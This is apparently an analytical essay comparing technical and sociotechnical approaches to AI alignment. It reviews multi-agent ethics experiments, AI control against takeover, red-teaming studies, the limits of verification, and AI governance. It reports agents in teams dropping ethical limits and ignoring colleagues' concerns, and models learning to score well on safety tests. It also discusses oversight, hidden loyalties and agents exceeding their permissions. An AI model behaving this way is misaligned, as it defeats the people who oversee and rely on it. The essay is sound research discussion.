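- *Dividing the work.* Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to lose sight of ethical limits that nobody had written into their part of the task. For the news task, 30 of the 50 single-agent runs combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines written entirely in capitals. Teams mostly relied on a language model without such safeguards.
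- *Failing to correct one another.* Some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Others ignored them, and then stopped including them in later emails. In the software teams, agents that reviewed a colleague's work tended to run the existing tests and approve it.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

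| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings, so the narrow work of training a better model can improve teams too. In the news task, single agents and teams became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap remained. The gap also varies by developer. Shen and colleagues found a similarly large one with Anthropic's Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

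Großmann concludes from this and other experiments that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned agents is not guaranteed to be aligned as a whole. In another experiment, agents that conformed to their neighbours could push a whole population towards the opposite of the position each would have taken by default. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, where each player gains by letting others pay for something everyone shares. Großmann acknowledges that none of the group experiments he reviews establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments are good evidence that developers should test teams as well as individual models, but they do not show how perfectly aligned agents would behave together.

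The experiments also complicate the advice to organise AI agents as people organise a bank. *Artificial Organisations* recommends compartments, but Shen and colleagues found that compartments did harm. The findings probably differ because the team in *Artificial Organisations* had an agent whose job was to check the whole document, while no agent in Shen and colleagues' teams clearly had the job of upholding the ethical limits.

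### A town that cannot read its letters

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from teams to public institutions in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a position paper that reports no experiment of its own. They describe government as a loop in which officials take in demands from the public, process them and report decisions back. They argue that AI can flood the intake of demands and make the processing opaque, so that decisions no longer reflect what people want, even if every model is aligned with its user's intentions and with human values.

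Suppose a town asks for comments on closing a clinic, and its staff can read 2,000 letters. Five hundred residents write one each. A company that wants the site has its AI agents write 9,500 more, each polite, accurate and different. If the staff read a random 2,000, they will see about 100 from residents and 1,900 from the company. A developer who tested the letters one at a time would find nothing wrong.

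Campaigners have caused similar trouble without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents. Officials could use AI to sort the requests, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that sorting errors would then affect who gets heard.

Their claim is convincing for agents that simply do what their users want. It is less convincing for agents with good values, because an agent that cared about fair consultation might refuse to write the company's 9,500 letters. The harder case is when 10,000 people each ask an agent for three letters, because no agent does much harm by itself and none can see what the others are doing.

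### Three dangers and who can answer them

These arguments concern three different dangers, and neither framing has the better answer to all of them.

Restricted access, monitoring and a reliable off switch can stop an agent, or a group of agents with a shared aim, from seizing control if the agents are less capable than the safeguards around them. Shah and colleagues already plan to use such measures. If the agents are clearly more capable than their overseers, neither framing has a working solution, because technical researchers cannot yet reliably verify an agent's motives and sociotechnical methods depend on observing its behavior. Institutions can still prohibit anyone from building or releasing such an agent.

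Researchers could measure how quickly present methods weaken by having a series of increasingly capable models attack the same overseers. If the overseers caught 95% of attacks both by a model at their own level and by models several generations ahead, the objection would be much weaker. If the figure fell to 60% for the more advanced models, that would be a strong reason not to rely on the same oversight for still more capable agents. The technical framing would offer a better answer if researchers could reliably find hidden aims that testers had deliberately trained into a model.

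*Many obedient agents do harm together.* Here the sociotechnical framing has the better answer, because institutions have long used fees, quotas and identity checks to share out limited attention. The town could accept one letter per resident, though an identity check might exclude people without identity documents. These tools have only a short record with AI agents. If agents could easily impersonate residents, the town's limit would fail, and officials would need another way to find out what residents think. Inside a single company, better training might be enough. We would have evidence for this if teams of newer models matched single agents across many unfamiliar tasks without anyone redesigning the teams.

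People could use obedient agents to take power. Solving the narrow problem could make this worse, because a dictator's AI general would carry out orders that some human officers would refuse. Askell and colleagues want Claude to provide a similar check by refusing to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. But a developer who can train a refusal into a model may also be able to train it out. Courts, elections and divided command have limited power for much longer, but they too depend on people who can disobey. The sociotechnical answer therefore works best while rulers and companies still need many people's cooperation. It would be much weaker if one person could run an army or a police force mainly with agents that always obeyed. Outside inspectors could strengthen it if they proved able to find secret loyalties that testers had planted in a model, and if they had the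 legal power to stop a model from being used.

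## Which framing yields problems that can be solved and checked?

Inspectors who search a model for a secret loyalty know what would count as finding one. This clarity is much of the narrow problem's appeal. Its defenders can object that even if critics with a sociotechnical framing are right about what causes harm, they may have no problem that anyone can solve, or no way to tell whether it has been solved.

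### What a wider problem loses

One question about the hospital's AI agent is whether it falsifies readmission records, and another is whether it leaves the town's patients and families better off.

For the question about records, the unit of analysis is the agent and the target is an honest record. The work also has an end point. If the agent falsified one record in every 1,000, an auditor who checked 3,000 random records would have only a 5% chance of finding none, so a clean audit is good evidence that the true rate is lower. If the auditor finds false records, the developer has to fix the agent.

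The question about the town has none of these features. The unit could be the hospital, the town or the regional labour market. Days of care, lost wages and a wife's exhaustion all matter, but there is no common scale for them. The answer changes whenever a nurse retires, so an audit can't settle it. And if things go badly, the managers, the developer, the insurer and the nursing service can each blame another.

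Analysts can make part of a sociotechnical problem checkable by asking a narrower question, such as how many patients went home last month with a need that nobody had agreed to meet. A nurse could count them by telephone, and a hazard analysis such as STPA can produce such questions systematically. But the count would leave out a patient whose daughter agreed to provide the care and then lost her job. Sociotechnical researchers, like technical ones, therefore have to narrow their problem before they can check anything, and they can narrow it badly.

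### Papers that do not state their target

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examines how language processing researchers handle this step. Dönmez and Falenska started with 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. They kept papers whose abstracts matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences", and used software to remove clusters on other topics, such as medical text. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and kept the 281 on text systems with a sociotechnical focus.

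The annotators described in their own words what each paper was trying to align, and wrote "underspecified" if the abstract did not make this clear. After the researchers merged similar labels, "underspecified" was the most common. Close reading of the papers on values, morals and culture also showed that some used "values" loosely, for whatever could be measured or optimised, including preference ratings and patterns inside a model.

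The labels come from titles and abstracts, and a paper may well state its target later. The survey also does not show that sociotechnical work is vaguer than other alignment work, because it covers only papers with a social focus. Dönmez and Falenska define sociotechnical alignment as concerning the social desirability of AI behaviour, which a paper can study without looking at any organisation that uses the model. The largest group in the corpus, 75 papers, treats alignment as optimising a model for preferences or for several objectives at once. The survey is therefore evidence against technical researchers as much as against their critics, since many of these papers apply standard technical methods to a social target that they leave vague.

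Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers state the behaviour they want, the norm or value behind it, whose judgements they used, and how far their results should generalise. For the housing association's repair assistant, researchers might specify replies that are polite by the tenants' standards, as rated by a sample of tenants. They can write this down without agreeing that politeness matters most. Dönmez and Falenska accept that greater precision does not settle which norms should govern a system.

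Technical researchers can also lose sight of their purpose by choosing problems because they are clear. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. They found that papers in the cluster on safe reinforcement learning tended towards mathematically well-defined problems, such as whether a method converges. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most studied was noise and outliers in data, and the least studied was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an agent would accept correction. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of AI takeover happens, so the true imbalance was probably smaller. Still, the order is what one would expect if researchers preferred problems with clear answers.

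### Three layers of tests

The best-known attempt to make the wider problem measurable comes from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide tests into three layers, each of which takes in more of the context:

- *Capability* tests examine the AI system and its parts, for example by counting how often it states a falsehood.
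- *Human interaction* tests examine people using it, for example whether they believe the falsehood, and whether a warning label helps.
- *Systemic impact* tests examine the institutions and economy around it, for example whether the public's trust in shared sources of news declines.

The second layer can cancel out an improvement in the first. Imagine that one repair assistant gives tenants wrong legal advice in 8% of its answers, and a newer one in 2%. Tenants distrust the older assistant and act on only a quarter of its advice. The newer one sounds like a solicitor, so they act on all of its advice. In both cases, 2% of answers lead a tenant to act on wrong advice, so tenants are no safer even though the developer can truthfully report a fourfold reduction in errors.

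Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety test for generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most of the tests were in the capability layer, and tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Even areas with many tests had gaps. Of 83 tests for misrepresentation and toxicity, 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with stereotypes linking occupations to men or women. The researchers suggest that tests clustered in the capability layer partly because announcements of big new models mostly reported capability tests.

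Time is probably another reason. A developer can run a capability test overnight and repeat it on the next model, but an experiment with tenants takes weeks. Systemic impact is even harder to measure, because many other things affect trust in the news and some effects appear only after millions of people have started using a system. Researchers can measure something at the outer layers, but there is still no single unit or responsible party.

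### STAR

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), short for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming", shows what a sociotechnical test can add at the capability layer. Red teaming a language model takes people to attack it and people to judge whether each attack worked, and *STAR* changed both the attacking and the judging. The study collected 8,360 conversations between 225 attackers and a proprietary model in January 2024, and 286 people judged the results.

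Software assembled each attacker's instructions from up to five parts: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the attacker's choice, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. This spread the attacks fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender. Two people then judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the attack targeted a group, the judges normally belonged to it. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

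The researchers also had outsiders judge some of the conversations, to see whether matching judges to the targeted group mattered. Members of the targeted group said that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper gives the outsiders' figure for the two rules combined as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the separate figures are safer to use. The model was also more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which separate tests of race and gender would have missed.

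A developer who chose judges without regard to who they were could therefore have underestimated hate speech by several percentage points. Even careful judges did not agree closely, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreed about whether a hateful character in a story breaks the rule, and adding judges would not settle that question. The study covered only English, race and gender.

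The researchers then compared their conversations with two earlier red-teaming collections and with real conversations in which users had flagged something undesirable. Software sorted samples of all four into 20 themes. Advice and recommendations, images and software, and refusals accounted for 55% of the conversations that users flagged, compared with 2% of the STAR conversations, 4% of an earlier collection from Anthropic and 18% of one from the hacking conference DEF CON.

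Some of this gap is intentional, since STAR was designed to test for hate speech, stereotypes and a few other harms. Users also flag what annoys them, which may not include a model's worst failures. Still, the comparison shows that red-teaming results are weak evidence of how often a model fails its ordinary users.

The state of evaluation in 2026 is less clear, because the survey of tests is three years old and the balance may have shifted. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) still presents the three layers as the framework to use, with capability tests as early indicators but not sufficient evidence of real harm. Researchers now test some things beyond a single model, as Shen and colleagues did with teams of agents, and government institutes run their own testing programmes. One 2026 proposal that Großmann cites would test whether rules, monitoring and sanctions stop AI agents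 from exhausting shared computing resources. These studies use different measures, so their results are hard to compare or combine.

Capability tests have become harder to trust. In a 2026 experiment that Großmann describes, researchers trained models on texts about how safety evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If a model can learn from its training texts how to do well on tests, a higher score may be no evidence of how it behaves with customers.

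### Is the narrow problem solvable?

The tractability objection assumes that the technical framing is more tractable. Großmann denies this, arguing that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable, and that solving it would not be sufficient. Even if people agreed on a target, they might be unable to guarantee that a system meets it, and a system that met it could still do harm in combination with other systems.

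One of Großmann's examples shows why the alignment target is a problem even for a narrow task. An AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on very similar binding, and the same help becomes dangerous. If alignment depends on consequences, nobody could have checked at the time whether the system was aligned. Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance, which makes alignment testable, but passing the test then no longer shows whether the consequences were good.

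Großmann's argument supports a weaker claim than "not solvable." Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and denies only that anyone can give a general guarantee across open-ended use. Much of the argument rests on results from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem.

### What the complexity results prove

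In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied neural networks built from simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU is either active, passing on a positive number unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Suppose a network has two ReLUs, one computing max(0, *x*) and the other max(0, −*x*), and its output is the first minus the second. An engineer can prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1 by checking the four combinations of states. If only the first unit is active, the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, the output is negative. Both cannot be active at once, and both are inactive only when *x* is 0, which makes the output 0.

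Each additional unit doubles the number of combinations, so 300 units have about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A suspected counterexample is therefore easy to check, but nobody knows a method guaranteed to find one quickly for every network.

The same paper reports proofs about 45 real networks with 300 units each, which were prototypes for a system that warns unmanned aircraft about collisions. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network will always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method worked because it could ignore many of the units, much as two of the four combinations in the small example took no work. The worst-case result is about the whole class of networks, and these 45 were easier than the worst case.

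The worst case is much harder for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses idealised transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other, and proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete. On standard assumptions, this means that the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the model. The problem is so hard because a small transformer can count up to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, where N grows with the model's size. If N is 4, that is 65,536, and if N is 8, it is about 10⁷⁷. A model could therefore behave perfectly on every input too short to finish the count, then fail on a longer one.

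No deployed model will ever receive an input of 10⁷⁷ symbols, so a limit on input length removes the most extreme cases. The search is still hard, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 words.

Großmann cites similar results, including a 2026 proof by Agarwal that no finite set of observations can in general certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) draws a much bigger conclusion, offering five lines of proof as "an airtight case" for the impossibility of alignment. Großmann takes from it the result that checking a strict safety requirement can be coNP-complete, which is about as hard as the ReLU problem. This limits what people can verify, but a system may be perfectly safe even if nobody can prove it.

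*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once, even for finite systems. A sound method never approves a system that breaks the specification, a complete method approves every system that meets it, and a tractable method finishes in reasonable time.

Engineers can cope with this by giving up completeness. An inspector may reject a bridge because its builder cannot show that it is safe, even if it would have stood for a century. In AI, the same approach means building only systems that people know how to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, prove that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They add that developers could still build an unlimited number of provably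 aligned systems from operations already proven to be aligned. They therefore want the guarantee to come from a system's architecture, not from inspecting a finished model.

Nobody has built a competitive language model that way, but developers can apply the idea to the software around a model. The hospital could add a short program that blocks submission of a discharge form until the named carer has confirmed by telephone. An engineer can check that program completely, even if the language model remains opaque. The rule comes from the hospital's hazard analysis, and it is the easiest part of the system to verify. The guarantee holds only as long as the agent cannot alter the program or fake the call, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers should not assume this.

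The properties that worry people most are the hardest to define precisely. "Far enough away" can be defined in metres, but nobody can yet translate "is trying to do what its operator wants" into a mathematical condition on a network. This lack of anything precise to verify matters more here than the complexity results, and Dönmez and Falenska found the same weakness in papers about social values.

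Without a proof, developers rely on tests, and ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of trials. Großmann points out that very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. The clean audit of 3,000 records rules out a failure rate much above 0.1%, but at that rate a system with 10 million uses a day would fail 10,000 times daily. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10 million would take about 30 million random trials without a failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore argues for severe tests, which try hard to make a safety claim fail, and argues that the 0.1% of cases a model got wrong are more informative than a score of 99.9%.

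### Does a better score mean less harm?

Narrowing a problem is useful if progress on the narrow version also reduces the harm people care about. Narrowing has sometimes failed badly by this standard. The health risk scores predicted costs well but underestimated Black patients' needs. A stand-in score can also stop tracking quality during training. Großmann cites an experiment in which optimising harder for such a score first raised the true measure of quality and then lowered it.

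Such cases show that the link can fail, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers would need to compare scores from before release with harm recorded afterwards. They could randomly assign one of four repair assistants to each of forty housing associations. The developers would first publish how often each assistant gives wrong legal advice. A year later, caseworkers who did not know which assistant a tenant had used would count the tenants who lost money or a home after following its advice. If the assistants with better scores did less harm, the score would be a useful predictor of harm, at least for advice to tenants. If they did not, the researchers would need to find out why, perhaps by measuring how often tenants acted on what they read. They should then repeat the comparison after the developers had trained the assistants to improve their scores, because that is when the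 score is most likely to stop predicting harm.

Sociotechnical methods need the same kind of test. Analysts who use STPA can show that they found hazards, but that is not evidence that families are better off. A health authority could introduce the carer's telephone confirmation in a random half of its hospitals, then count the patients in every hospital who went home without the care they needed.

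Neither experiment is possible for a takeover by AI, so researchers would have to use near misses. Companies already log what their agents do in internal use, and could check whether the models that did worse on a test of following limits were the ones that later exceeded their permissions. If the test did not predict even these small violations, there would be little reason to trust it about large ones. If it did predict them, the case for the narrow problem would be much stronger, although a model waiting for a better opportunity might commit no small violations.

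## What governments, institutes and laboratories have adopted

Only someone with the money or authority can run an experiment that compares test scores with later harm. Governments and AI companies now often describe their work as "sociotechnical", but using the word doesn't commit them to running such an experiment or acting on the result. Whether practice has changed depends on what people did because of each document, and whether anybody then examined a model, a company or a setting in which people use AI.

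### A research programme

In 2023, researchers from AI safety and from the study of AI's present harms met at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley to look for work they could share. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, turned those discussions into 15 proposals in three areas:

- *Effective AI governance* includes clearer liability for harm, support for whistleblowers, and experiments to find out which forms of public deliberation produce lasting agreement.
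- *Understanding AI systems* includes studying accidents with methods such as Leveson's STAMP, and testing the reward models that developers use in RLHF.
- *Improving AI's social impacts* includes surveys of what people experience on social media, and ways to tell when an AI system is manipulating someone.

Some of these proposals would change technical work. For example, Curtis and colleagues want researchers to judge an interpretability method partly by testing whether it helps people predict what a model will do. They also want developers to examine reward models directly, because outsiders can attack a public chatbot but not the private reward model behind it, which the company may reuse to train other systems.

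The agenda leaves out proposals that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured, and ideas that had little support or that nobody was available to discuss in depth. This is reasonable for a research agenda, but it removes some of the remedies that a sociotechnical diagnosis most often calls for, such as an inspector who could overrule the hospital's managers. Curtis and colleagues do say that deliberation about AI needs real power over decisions, and they warn against "democracy washing". They also admit that they needed more experts in social justice, law and international governance.

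Direct effects of the agenda are hard to find. The paper's entry on the research site SSRN lists Samuel Curtis, a co-author, at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but this does not show that the institute adopted any of the proposals.

Talks at the Stanford workshop of November 2023 showed some of the obstacles. Valenzuela and Harding report that Rishi Bommasani of Stanford described an index that rates AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency. No developer disclosed how its main model affected people once it was in use. A regulator who wanted to govern those uses would first have to find out what they were. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that the effect of an evaluation depends on its topic, and that one suggesting a model might promote terrorism is more likely to have consequences. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described how online forums, forecasting,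 research and prizes hold the AI safety community together, and thought fairness researchers could learn from this. If she is right, the technical framing may owe some of its influence to good organisation as well as good arguments.

### What officials meant by the word

In their 2024 policy brief for Data & Society, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf complained that policymakers and companies used "sociotechnical" loosely or left it undefined. They thought some technologists used the word to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's responsibility, which is the opposite of what Trist meant. In their view, the approach is meant to make developers, deployers and regulators accountable for a technology's social effects as well as for whether it works. This suggests judging official documents by whether they made anyone responsible for something new.

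The best-known example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023), a general guide to managing AI risk that the agency wrote with more than 240 organisations over 18 months. NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature", meaning that social forces influence them. Chen and Metcalf regard statements of this kind as truisms unless they lead to a different analysis. Parts of the guide do lead to one, because NIST asks organisations to balance qualities such as safety, privacy and fairness according to the context in which they use a system. The framework is voluntary, but a housing association that followed this advice would have to decide how much its AI repair assistant should know about tenants' health.

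The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute the mission of building "sociotechnical infrastructure", so that people can learn what dangers advanced AI poses and govern the technology. It lists four areas for early tests: misuse by criminals and other malicious users, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The tests of effects on society were to cover harms such as discrimination and loss of trust in institutions, and to draw on usage data and incident reports collected after release. The other three areas mostly concern the AI system itself.

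The institute's plan therefore included work on deployment, but nobody outside the institute had to do anything. The UK government said that the institute was not a regulator, would not decide which systems could be released and would not label any system "safe". Companies would share information voluntarily. The institute also houses the secretariat for what became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report on advanced AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The government ruled out policy recommendations in the report, which Dobbe criticised for confusing reliable models with safe ones.

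### What ARIA measured

NIST went beyond adopting language in 2024, when it announced a testing programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, the programme aims to account for what happens when people use AI in real settings. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

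Each application did one or more of three tasks, each a harmless stand-in for a serious risk. In *TV Spoilers*, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. *Meal Planner* represented the risks of personalised advice, such as harmful bias, and the travel planner *Pathfinder* represented the risk of confident false statements. NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts, with a red team, and with ordinary testers who imagined that they wanted, say, a recipe. A chatbot broke its rule if it withheld permitted information or released forbidden information, so it couldn't pass by refusing every question.

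Annotators then judged 508 conversations. They found a broken rule in 49 of the 267 judgements that NIST had calibrated (18%). In 111 of the 741 uncalibrated judgements where they gave an answer, they couldn't tell whether a rule had been broken, even though the rule could be about something as simple as the plot of *Friends*.

NIST combined the annotators' labels with the testers' questionnaires into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples.

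| Test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red team | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary testers | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three results. NIST (2025) warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each did a different task. A and B looked safer with fixed prompts than with ordinary testers, while C looked much more dangerous with fixed prompts.

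The questionnaires don't explain this difference. Annotators answered five questions about both the fixed prompts and the ordinary testers' conversations, and averaging only those five gives 0.72 against 2.13 for A, 2.29 against 2.88 for B, and 6.30 against 2.84 for C. The prompts may explain part of it. NIST's fixed list for the meal planner included a series of awkward requests, such as one for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a barbecue would make.

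The numbers are small, however. For A and B, every questionnaire score from the ordinary testers falls exactly on a step of the scale, as it would if only one person had filled in the questionnaire. The pilot therefore shows that NIST can run such a comparison, but it is weak evidence of how far fixed tests usually mislead.

ARIA examines people using an application, the middle of Weidinger and colleagues' three layers, but does not examine organisations. If a housing association submitted its repair assistant, NIST could find out whether tenants understood the replies, but not whether the dispatcher ignored one estate's emergencies. A bad result has no consequences, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight, reporting or certification.

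### Duties on the organisations that use AI

Some rules bind the users of AI. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University discusses requirements that the Biden administration imposed on US federal agencies and that, according to the essay, the Trump administration left intact. Agencies must test the AI systems they use and involve the people affected in designing them, including in decisions about how to reduce risks. These rules apply to a deployment, whichever company built the model. But each agency tests its own systems and chooses how to consult people, and the rules only recommend that the testers be separate from the builders.

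The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI in particular contexts, sets duties for other systems according to their level of risk, and adds duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers mostly evaluate themselves, and the main exception is for systems that are, or form a safety component of, certain products. Technical standards turn the Act's general duties into the checks that companies carry out. Chen and Metcalf found that European Parliament committees had wanted these standards to consider "democratic and sociotechnical aspects" as well, but the proposal failed.

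Chen and Metcalf use an American example to show that mentioning the context in a law is not enough. In 2016, Congress required home health aides paid by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to log their work in an app that tracks their location. Lawmakers said that the system should be "minimally burdensome", but federal officials gave little guidance on how to achieve this, and the states' policies and the apps' designs were intrusive. Much of the aides' work doesn't divide into tasks that an app can record, and many aides felt watched or treated as suspects.

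### Why a model is easier to govern

Supporters of governing models have good practical reasons. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors who can each complete 25 inspections a year. If ten companies build the main models and 10,000 organisations use them, the inspectors could visit every developer 50 times a year, or every user once every 20 years. A model is also the same for all its customers on the day of its release, while an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, changes as its staff come and go.

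Even people inside an organization can miss how a system will be used there. Chen and Metcalf describe Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that warned staff at Duke University Hospital about sepsis. Its designers had thought carefully about doctors' authority over diagnosis, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of running the system and explaining its results, so the hospital had to train staff the designers had overlooked. An inspector would have had to spend time on the wards to learn who was doing this work.

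The Knight essay gives two further arguments for acting at the level of the model. Controls on training and release can reduce the risk of misuse in many later applications at once, and some outputs are harmful in any context, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept for images of child abuse. Timing is another reason, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people can copy them and no regulator can recall every copy. A rule that applied only to customers would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

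The essay nonetheless describes many of the objections as compelling, and says that it aims to structure the debate, not settle it. One of its examples is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The broken levee led to a new flood-control system costing $14.5 billion, although weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The analogy supports the essay less than it seems to, because a levee that held would have saved lives, as better public services would have, and it may well have been right to repair the levee first.

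The essay's comparison with cars is more useful. Manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse", the predictable ways in which people misuse a car, even if the contract forbids them. Similarly, a chatbot's safety training can weaken over a very long conversation, and some users will have such conversations even if the terms of service prohibit them. A regulator could therefore require a developer to test for foreseeable use without inspecting customers, which would bring part of the context of use into the regulation of the model.

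It would still leave the developer to decide what is foreseeable. The essay draws on research into corporate self-regulation, which found that companies lack independence, know less than others about the values at stake, and tend to filter out the information about risk that regulators want. Some scholars reply that there is no realistic alternative because companies have so much more expertise and money than governments. The essay proposes bringing outside experts into the work and sharing the tools for it. It cites the effort against child sexual abuse material, in which several kinds of institution cooperate and shared infrastructure lowers the cost for each. Small users of AI would benefit most. A housing association, for example, can't design its own tests, but it could run one that a public body had designed for landlords.

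### Voluntary tools in 2026

Neither national institute still has "safety" in its name. The US AI Safety Institute is now CAISI. In 2024, Data & Society highlighted a federal advisory committee's advice that the US institute should treat safety as "an expansive field", covering broader social concerns as well as model engineering. The Knight essay contrasts the wide range of methods in official frameworks with the narrower technical work of public bodies such as CAISI.

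Britain's AI Safety Institute has changed its mission along with its name, and is now the AI Security Institute. After a year, it described its purpose as giving governments an "empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI. It now offers them a "scientific understanding" of the risks and also develops ways to reduce them. It has moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office. Neither version of the mission uses the word "sociotechnical", but the institute's first-year review still included research on how AI's harms would affect society and whether AI could manipulate whole populations.

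NIST, by contrast, has moved towards more detailed methods for testing AI in use. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a framework called TEVV-Athlon. According to a notice from UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, the framework takes organisations through four stages of designing tests for the real risks of their own systems. In September, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations in the style of ARIA. These documents are more useful to a hospital or a landlord than a general statement that AI is sociotechnical, because they explain how to carry out a test. But using them is voluntary, and the hospital's managers have little reason to do so when their figures look excellent.

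Laboratories have also allowed outsiders to investigate, though on limited terms. Wijk and colleagues agreed on a scope with OpenAI under which they examined one incident, including the test in which it happened, but not the company itself.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* remains voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. Curtis and colleagues suggested adding guidance on Leveson's method of analysing risk. If the revised version included this guidance and the government required its own agencies to follow it, an agency that wanted to use AI to decide benefit claims would first have to identify who could notice a wrong decision and who had the power to correct it.
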